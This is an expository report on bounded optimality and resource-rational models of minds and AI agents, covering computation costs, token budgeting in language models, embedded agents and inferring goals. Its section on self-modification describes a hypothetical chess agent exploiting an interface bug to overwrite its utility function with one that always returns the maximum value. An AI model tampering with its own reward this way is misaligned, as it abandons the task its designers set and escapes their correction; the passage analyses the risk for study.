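A theorist can make any behaviour optimal by assigning no penalty to the mental procedure that produces it and a prohibitively large penalty to every other procedure. No one proposes penalties this crude, but the same problem can arise in milder forms. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher who finds a mismatch between the model and the data can revise the assumed limits and try again.

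The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects that, for most experimental tasks, researchers can find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational without too much difficulty. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter tells them. They may be choosing well with a distorted sense of probability, or choosing badly with a less distorted one. Rahnev argues that a claim about human rationality needs a model whose limits the researcher has fixed in advance. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that a model can predict a rule of thumb or a muted response to new evidence, depending on how it represents cognitive effort.

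Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either base their assumed limits on evidence or test them. They also describe optimality as a tool for finding hypotheses about the mind, and agree with Rahnev that the tool's successes cannot prove that people are resource-rational. Their reply answers the objection when researchers can separately measure the resources that thinking uses, such as clock time in chess. It works less well when researchers infer those resources from the same behaviour they want to explain.

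An exchange about a weight illusion shows how much can depend on such assumptions. People lift a 250-gram box, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size. They report that the single box feels heavier than all three. Eric Mandelbaum and three colleagues argue that limited resources cannot explain this. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them.

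Whether this explanation works depends on the typical volume and density. Suppose people move each estimate halfway towards its typical value, and the typical volume is 2.5 boxes. If the typical density is 120 grams per box, the single box seems to weigh 324 grams and the stack 307. If it is 200 grams per box, the single box seems to weigh 394 grams and the stack 417, so the illusion disappears. Both densities lie between those of the stack and the single box, so the explanation requires measuring independently what people expect.

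Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs suggest the stricter remedy of using the same kind of limit in every area of psychology, a limit on how much information a person can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths accept that this could unify models of how people represent things, but argue that people also have limited time to compute with those representations.

### Paying for information

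Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a theory of choice that also measures effort in units of information. The agent starts with a default, $p_0(a)$, which is the probability of taking each action $a$ without deliberating. It may change these probabilities to $p(a)$, but pays for the change. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\, U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the agent keeps the default. Each unit of divergence subtracts $1/\beta$ from the expected utility, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for deliberation.

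To find the best probabilities, differentiate with respect to each $p(a)$. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative has to equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every action:

$$U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left( \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1 \right) = \lambda$$

Solving for $p(a)$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\, e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

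Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities 1 and 0, and its default is to choose each half the time. With $\beta = 2$, it chooses the better action with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or about 0.88.

| Probability of the better action | Expected utility | Divergence | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.653 |

The agent still takes the worse action 12% of the time, because the penalty for choosing more reliably would exceed the gain. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the agent keeps its default, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it almost always takes the better action. *Decision, Inference, and Information* notes that penalising information use in this way generally leads to random choice. An agent with full memory and no penalty on computation, by contrast, never gains from randomising.

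The agent's choice also depends on the default. If the agent would choose the better action only 1% of the time by default, the same $\beta$ raises this to 7%. A theorist who can choose both the default and $\beta$ freely can fit any probability of choosing the better of two actions, except exactly 0 or 1. As with other costs, the theory makes a real prediction only when the theorist fixes both beforehand or uses the same values across several tasks.

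This measure of effort leaves out the computation needed to find which action is better. For example, an agent might have to say whether a number is odd or even, and by default gives each answer half the time. Moving from that default to certainty is a divergence of 0.69, whether the number is 13 or the 87,653rd digit of π. The digit of π takes far more computation, but the measure leaves this out because the formula takes the utility of each answer as given.

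Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, raise a similar objection to rate-distortion theory, the theory of compression that Bates and his colleagues use. The theory accounts for the resources needed to store a compact description but not those needed to discover it. For example, someone who hears the notes D, E and F may store them as "start at D and go up". If B follows and then repeats, the listener has to revise this description.

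Zhou and colleagues therefore limit how many descriptions a learner can try and how far back it can revise them, as well as how much it can store. In their experiment, people learned melodies note by note, recalled them and predicted how they would continue. A model that had all these limits and reused patterns from earlier melodies predicted people's choices better than the alternatives tested. So a limit on information can be part of a good model of human learning, but it does not replace a limit on computation.

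### Forgetful players can cooperate

More memory can't lower the best score available to a single agent in a fixed task, because the agent can leave the extra memory unused. More memory can lower that score in a game, where the other players respond to what the agent is able to do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

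If they play ten rounds, a player might cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If both do this, they cooperate throughout and each gets 30 points. But a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last gets 27 + 5 = 32. Both players can see this, so neither expects cooperation in the tenth round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players with unlimited reasoning therefore defect every time and get 10 points each.

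Theorists model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Cooperating until the opponent defects needs only two states. Cooperating nine times and then defecting needs ten, because the automaton has to count the rounds. With nine or fewer, it must return to an earlier state by the tenth round and cooperate again.

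If both players have between two and nine states, neither can count to ten, so neither can gain by defecting, and each gets 30 points. Defecting in the ninth round as well as the tenth gives 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, which is no better than cooperating, and starting earlier is worse.

This simple argument needs fewer states than rounds. Russell and Subramanian describe a much stronger theorem that Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists even if the players have many more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The players can use up each other's memory by requiring long patterns of moves, which leaves too little memory to count the rounds.

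Russell and Subramanian see this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. The players choose programs before the game, and each program is the best available reply to the other. But the limit must apply to both players. In the ten-round game, a player who secretly gained a tenth state could earn 2 more points by defecting at the end. If both players knew such an upgrade was possible, cooperation could unravel again.

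### Agents inside their world

So far, this report has treated the machine that runs the agent's program as separate from the environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive an agent's limits from the fact that it is part of the world. They build on the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any agent to learn a perfect fixed way of acting. Under this hypothesis, an agent should keep adapting to its present circumstances.

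For example, a device might visit 1,000 rooms in random order and spend 50 steps in each. In every room, one of two buttons scores a point at each step, and the device can spend a step looking to see which. It has too little memory to record the right button for every room, but it can look on entering a room, remember the result and press the right button for the remaining 49 steps. If it stops updating its memory, it presses the right button only about half the time. The best program for this device therefore keeps learning and forgetting, although its code never changes.

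Lewandowski and colleagues formalise the idea with environments that can carry out any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern that occupies a finite region, with some cells serving as input, some as output and some as memory. The agent's cells follow the same rule as the rest of the grid.

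Under a condition on where the agent's inputs lie, the rest of the grid is provably a partially observable Markov decision process for that agent. The agent's limits follow from its finite size, so the theorist doesn't have to impose them separately. A larger agent has a larger capacity, but it is always smaller than the world's.

In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal if its objective is to maximise interactivity. Roughly, an agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Repeating one action forever is too simple to score well, and acting on coin tosses is too unpredictable. The experiments measure interactivity by how much lower the agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops.

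Almost by definition, then, an agent that stops learning gains nothing on this measure. Stopping can be best under other objectives. For example, an agent that gets a perfect look at the ten-step device learns its setting in the first step and has nothing more to learn. The result supports continual learning as a goal for agents that seek new and learnable experience, but a designer with another goal has to check whether the task keeps changing or exceeds the agent's memory.

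Continual learning was also hard in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues found that deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind in AI, had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler, sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew.

Being part of the world also causes problems for agents with unlimited computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think. The paper studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and its percepts with a single model, as if the same laws produced both.

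Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers settings A and B equally likely, and its model predicts that an agent presses button a 90% of the time in setting A and 10% of the time in setting B. Once it presses a, its probability for A rises to 0.9, although it has observed nothing new. Ordinary AIXI would keep the probability at 0.5, because it does not treat its choice of button as evidence about the setting.

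This can prevent it from learning even a trivial environment. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, each percept repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint model never converges to this rule. The total probability that the joint model assigns to the percepts received so far falls towards zero, whereas in ordinary AIXI's model this probability stays above a fixed positive level.

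However, Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate a sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the proof doesn't show that it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial remedy for the joint model, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, like those in AIXI's own prior. If the model rescales them at each step to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in which the interaction continues forever. Whether this extends to environments with chance is an open question.

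Wyeth and Hutter's preferred solution is an earlier design, reflective AIXI. Ordinary AIXI considers only environments that are easier to compute than AIXI, so it cannot fully model a world that contains an agent like itself. Reflective AIXI gives the agent and its possible environments access to the same hypothetical device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs with access to it will do. The agent can then include its own behaviour in its model of the world. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving its own program.

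## What the difference changes in the design of agents

An agent may score lower than its designer hoped because it has too little information, too small a machine or a poor program. These problems need different fixes, and a designer can use perfect rationality and bounded optimality together to tell them apart.

### Three gaps

The comparison uses four scores. An omniscient agent, which knows the state of the world from the start, has the highest. Next are $f_{\text{opt}}$, the best agent function for the percepts the agent receives, and then $l_{\text{opt}}$, the best program its machine can run. The program the designer actually built is last. Suppose the designer of the ten-step device with a perfect look, one bit of memory and only deterministic programs built the program that always presses a.

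| Gap | Scores | Size | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient agent to $f_{\text{opt}}$ | 10 to 9 | 1 | Missing information | Better or earlier percepts |
| $f_{\text{opt}}$ to $l_{\text{opt}}$ | 9 to 7.4 | 1.6 | The machine | More memory or speed |
| $l_{\text{opt}}$ to the program built | 7.4 to 6 | 1.4 | The design | A better program for the same machine |

The score of 7.4 belongs to the program that keeps looking in setting B because it can't remember having seen B.

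The gaps add up to 4 points, but the gains from the remedies do not add up so neatly.

| Change to the device | Score if the program stays the same | Score with the best program for the changed device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.4 |
| A third internal state | 6 | 9 |
| The first percept shows the setting | 6 | 10 |

If the first percept shows the setting, one bit is enough to remember it, so a better sensor removes the loss caused by the machine's limits as well as the loss caused by the poor sensor. Neither a better sensor nor more memory helps the program that always presses a, because it ignores both its percepts and its memory. A designer who blamed the hardware for the low score could buy both upgrades, and the device would still score 6.

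Getting information earlier can also save computation. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives an invented example of a program that receives a text in four blocks, one second apart, and has to answer a question about it within half a second of the end. If the question comes first, the program can count only what matters, which takes 1.25 seconds of processor time. If the question comes last, the program can still always answer on time by indexing everything as it arrives, but this takes 3.25 seconds of processor time. A smaller machine with only 2.75 seconds available still has enough time if the question comes first, but not enough to build the full index if it comes last. The best remaining option Zhang considers is to guess the question in advance, which works 60% of the time.

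For real systems, designers usually know only the first and last of the four scores. They can measure the score of the program they built by testing it, and they can often work out the omniscient score in hindsight. To find the score of $f_{\text{opt}}$, they would need the probabilities of all the environments the agent might meet and the solution to a planning problem that may be intractable. To find the score of $l_{\text{opt}}$, they would have to search through every program the machine can run, which is practical only for tiny machines like the two-state device. But if they find another program that scores higher on the same machine, they know the design gap is at least the difference between the two programs' scores.

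### How language models divide their effort

Experiments on language models can supply such bounds. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation. A model with several problems and a fixed number of tokens has to divide the tokens among the problems.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. Each question showed its point value, and the models could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them. Five were fairly small open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

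The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The correlation between a question's position in the exam and its place in the order of work averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean exact agreement. The models used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams. The correlation between position and tokens was −0.17 with 5 questions and −0.48 with 20. Point values had little effect, and their correlation with tokens, averaged over the seven models, was 0.11 in the longest exams and lower in the shorter ones. In the longest exams, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

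A model that skips questions may still be choosing well. To check, Fan and colleagues gave the models each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated the points earned per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model chose to work on overlapped by 59% with those that had earned it the most points per token, exactly the overlap expected by chance. About a third of the tokens went to questions the model had got wrong even with the 40,960-token budget.

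Question order mattered most when it was misleading. In exams where easy questions earned the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hard questions came first. Telling the models to plan their budget spread their work more evenly. In the longest exams, this raised the share of questions the open models worked on from 40% to 54%, but these models still did not favour the more valuable questions.

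Fan and colleagues tested a very simple controller that split the budget equally and presented each question separately. With 5 questions, it scored 2.6 points less on average than letting the models divide the budget themselves. With 20, it scored 5 points more, and every model improved. The design gap on long exams is therefore at least 5 points, since the controller used the same models and the same budget. Part of that gain may come from the separate prompts, which also stop the questions from interfering with one another.

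Models seem to adapt better within a single problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models 3,000 puzzles in which the model must work out which two of up to 16 switches control an outcome. Each puzzle gives the logical rule and the results of several trials. A model can check each pair of switches in turn against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and cross out the pairs that each trial rules out.

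Crossing out pairs requires keeping track of all the remaining ones, so it is worthwhile only if the trials rule out many of them. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. Suppose half the switches are on in a trial. If the rule is that both switches in the pair must be on, a positive outcome leaves only 28 pairs. If exactly one must be on, a positive outcome leaves 64 pairs and a negative outcome leaves 56.

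The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few switches, and shifted towards crossing out as the number of switches grew. They shifted less when the rule was "exactly one" or its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without an explicit reward for saving computation.

The models shifted in the direction expected if they were weighing computation against benefits. But the study did not calculate which method needed less computation for each puzzle, so it can't show that they switched at the right point. The numbers of pairs and trials predicted the choice only weakly, with a fit of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

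These results are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues. A model can choose a method for one puzzle using only the information in that puzzle. But to divide a token budget, it has to compare the benefit of using another token on the current question with the benefit of using it elsewhere, which it can't determine from the current question alone. Neither study tested the leading closed models of 2026, which may do better.

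### Rewarding economical reasoning

Designers can try to close the design gap through training. Standard training rewards a reasoning model only for a correct final answer, so the model gets the same reward whether it reached that answer directly or through many unnecessary steps.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such detours help by interrupting a version of DeepSeek-R1 at different points in its reasoning and making it answer immediately. When the model wrote more than 40 segments of reasoning, the later segments did not steadily improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it. On harder questions, a majority vote over several answers, each based on fewer segments, was often more accurate for the same computation.

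Their training method adds a bonus for progress. Let $J(c)$ be the probability of a correct answer if the model stops after reasoning $c$. A further segment $z$ then earns

$$J(c, z) - J(c)$$

This resembles the value of computation before subtracting the cost. A segment that helps only in combination with a later one, like the delivery robot's first calculation when the road took 24 minutes, earns no bonus, but the reward for the final answer can still give it credit.

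Qu and colleagues tried the method on a small model that averaged 54.5% on five mathematics tests. Their training raised the average to 55.9%, standard training raised it to 55.0%, and a simple penalty on length lowered it to 50.8%. The improvement in accuracy is small, partly because the model had already been through similar training. The improvement in efficiency is larger, as Qu and colleagues report that their method uses tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as standard training.

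*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to divide a token budget among problems. Before each problem, the model either predicts the length of its solution (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or skips the problem. In the final stage of training, a correct answer earns a reward only if the predicted length was also right.

In the tests, the model must attempt three problems in a fixed order. When the harder problems came early and the budget was 512 tokens, the training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 0.49 without this training.

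Better rationing explains only part of this gain. With 4,096 tokens, when the budget matters much less, training still raised the score from about 0.64 to 1.13. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without cost predictions, rewarding it only for correct answers. That version scored higher than the full method at the training budget of 1,024 tokens (1.19 versus 1.12), but lower at 512 tokens (0.68 versus 0.93). The predictions therefore seem most useful when the budget is tighter than it was in training.

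In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalize computation instead of capping it. Their agent plays Atari games and receives a fixed penalty for each new decision. It chooses an action and how long to repeat it in a single step, which avoids an infinite regress where each controller needs another controller.

Across 46 games, the agent made an average of 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for DQN, a standard agent, and it scored higher in 75% of the games. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so the first agent got more playing time in each game. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains its better scores, because the games where it reduced its decisions the most were not generally the ones where its score improved the most.

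They set the penalty for each decision to the average reward that a trained DQN earned per decision, which is convenient for games but arbitrary. Some real tasks have a natural penalty. Orenstein and colleagues give the example of a computer that turns a solar panel towards the sun. Each unit of energy it uses for computing is a unit it cannot export to the grid, so the reward can be the energy exported.

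### Paying for information

Some agents lose utility when they gather percepts as well as when they compute. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, gathers information when the expected benefit outweighs the loss in reward. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can commit to a box, which ends the game, or first check whether a box contains the prize. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

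The table shows the average reward over 100 games. The percentages are the share of games in which the model acted exactly as a reference policy would.

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model does not receive the boxes' probabilities | 0.441 (11%) | 0.476 (23%) |
| Model receives the boxes' probabilities | 0.436 (20%) | 0.625 (94%) |

An omniscient agent would score 1, and the reference policy scored 0.649. Ding and colleagues take the low match rates as a failure to find the right decision rule. This interpretation isn't quite fair for the model that reasons without the probabilities, because the reference policy uses them.

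Without the probabilities, the best agent function treats the boxes as equally likely to hold the prize. If $\gamma$ is at most 0.5, it guesses immediately, for an expected score of 1/3. Otherwise it keeps checking until it has located the prize, for an expected score of $\gamma/3 + 2\gamma^2/3$. Its expected score averages about 0.50 over the values of $\gamma$ in the experiment. The model scored 0.476, so most of its shortfall came from missing information. A model that received the probabilities but did not write out its reasoning gained nothing from them, just as the device that always presses *a* gains nothing from a better sensor.

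(The reference policy is not always optimal either. As Ding and colleagues describe it, it commits when a box's probability is above $\gamma$ and otherwise checks the likeliest box. With three equally likely boxes and $\gamma = 0.4$, it checks first and expects 0.27, though an immediate guess is worth 0.33.)

In a more realistic task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could first retrieve a document, which again discounted the reward by a factor of $\gamma$. Retrieval is worthwhile if $\gamma$ times the chance of a correct answer with the document is at least the chance without it. Never retrieving earned 0.226 and always retrieving earned 0.213. When the model reasoned and decided for itself, it earned 0.283, or 0.293 if the prompt also gave an estimate of its chance of answering correctly without the document. The model's stated confidence was badly wrong until Ding and colleagues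 rescaled it using earlier questions.

A third task required writing code to read a file in an unknown format. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always tested the format first, even when running the code would have been a more efficient way to find out. With estimated probabilities for the formats, the model adjusted to how efficient each option was, but its reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

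Stronger models can also spend heavily on information that helps little. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast the results of language-model training runs, either from a single prompt or as agents that could open files and run code. The agents cost 2 to 5 times as much as the single prompt, or 4 to 18 times as much if they could also search the literature. On questions about fine-tuning, working as an agent raised Claude Opus 5's skill score by 0.09, or by 0.11 with search. On other questions its score changed by at most 0.07, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. Whether the 0.11 gain justified the extra cost depends on how much a better forecast is worth to the user.

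In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into a language model agent, which asks its user a question only when the expected gain in utility is greater than the burden on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 utility points when the burden was high.

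### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A guarantee for perfectly rational agents may fail for limited ones. One example concerns agents that can change their own programs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug would let the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value.

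If the agent values its future by whatever utility function it will have then, it makes the change and no longer needs to play well. If it uses its present utility function and foresees that the change would make its successor stop trying to win, it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by having each action specify both what the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. They prove that self-modification is harmless if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its present utility function. Such an agent needs no penalty for modifying itself, so it can still make useful changes such as speeding up its code. But the proof assumes that the agent always takes the best action.

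*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption. The agent's first choice only has to be within $\epsilon$ of the best discounted value. Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 point a step, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A perfect future is then worth 10 points. The agent may choose a successor that acts perfectly for 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards. The loss is 10 points when measured after step 44, but discounted back to the first choice it is $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097, which is within the limit.

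In general, the loss that the agent faces by step $t$ can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The limit on how much a self-modifying agent can lose grows exponentially until the agent may lose everything. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within $\epsilon$ of the best value in every situation never faces a loss of more than $\epsilon$.

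Errors in knowledge do not grow in this way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that optimises perfectly, but with a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 a step, can lose at most 0.2 points from any step onwards. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65. That is much more than the imperfect optimiser can lose at first, but the limit stays the same at every step because the agent never chooses a successor that it expects to do worse.

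These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. How much the result matters also depends on why the designer discounts rewards. If late rewards matter less to the designer, the total loss is still at most $\epsilon$. But a designer may care just as much about later steps and discount only to make planning easier. The discounted score then understates the damage. Under bounded optimality, such a designer would score whole programs by their undiscounted lifetime utility, so a program with a bad successor would score lower.

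### Mistaking limits for preferences

The same distinction matters when inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. If the observer assumes the agent has more knowledge or computing power than it does, the observer can mistake the agent's limits for preferences.

Suppose the designer of a two-button device assigns setting A a probability of 0.9, so the device presses button a ten times without checking the setting, which is actually B. An observer who knows the setting is B and assumes the device has the same information will conclude that the device prefers pressing a to scoring points.

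Limited memory can also mislead an observer. In setting B, the best deterministic one-bit device alternates between looking and pressing b. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can explain the first look as a way to get information, but not the other four. The behaviour would be optimal, however, if each look earned a point, as pressing the right button does. If a designer gave those inferred rewards to a new device with plenty of memory, one of its optimal policies would be to look ten times, which scores 10 points under the inferred rewards and none under the real ones.

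Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman proposed a remedy in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their observer infers an agent's beliefs, biases and preferences together, allowing for false beliefs and for discounting the future in a way that makes the agent abandon its own plans. People shown the same choices also explained them partly by such departures from optimal behaviour.

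But an observer who allows for more kinds of limits can explain the same behavior in more ways. In Ortega and Braun's theory, an agent with no default preference between two actions picks the better one 88% of the time, whether that action's advantage is 1 and $\beta = 2$ or its advantage is 2 and $\beta = 1$. From these choices alone, an observer can't tell whether the agent has a weak preference and deliberates easily or has a strong preference and deliberates with difficulty.

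Observing the agent under different conditions can help. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observers can fully determine even an optimal agent's rewards only if they see its behaviour in several environments, a result cited in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). Changing the machine can also help. With a third internal state, the best program for the two-button device looks only once, which shows that the extra looks compensated for too little memory.

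### What a competent agent must contain

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows the environment infers the agent's goal from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues' main result is about the related problem of inferring the environment from the behaviour of an agent whose goals are known.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state at every step, and that the transition probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent has a deterministic policy and accepts goals made up of several subgoals in order, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

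Anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals, and 0.07 if it can handle 101.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can turn left and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times in ten tries, or turn right and succeed if it opens more often than that. An optimal agent's first move shows which outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, "at most 6" has a 35% chance and "at most 7" has a 62% chance. The agent therefore turns right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7, so an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

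The agent's policy must therefore contain this information in some form, even if its designer never gave it a model of the environment. The theorem does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. It also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which Richens and colleagues prove can be optimal without their policies revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A specialised agent may not need a model either. The best program for the ten-step device serves only one goal, and it just looks and presses the matching button.

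Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise. For randomising agents, $\delta$ must be below 1/2, because an agent that knows nothing about the lever can toss a coin to turn left or right, then do its best, and succeed at least half as often as the best agent. An observer would learn nothing about the lever from that agent's first move.

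Related work weakens other assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent must have predictive internal states if it performs well on average across a range of prediction tasks, so it need not do well at every goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what an agent's memory must contain when the agent has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in.

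Richens and colleagues note that their method can also recover an agent's beliefs. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, the method estimates that model rather than the real environment. An observer who can set the agent's goals could then compare its beliefs with the facts to find out whether a strange choice comes from a mistake about the world.

The theorem also implies that if a machine is too small to hold an accurate enough model in any form, no program on it can be competent at every long goal. Even the best program for that machine must leave out some of these goals or fail more often.
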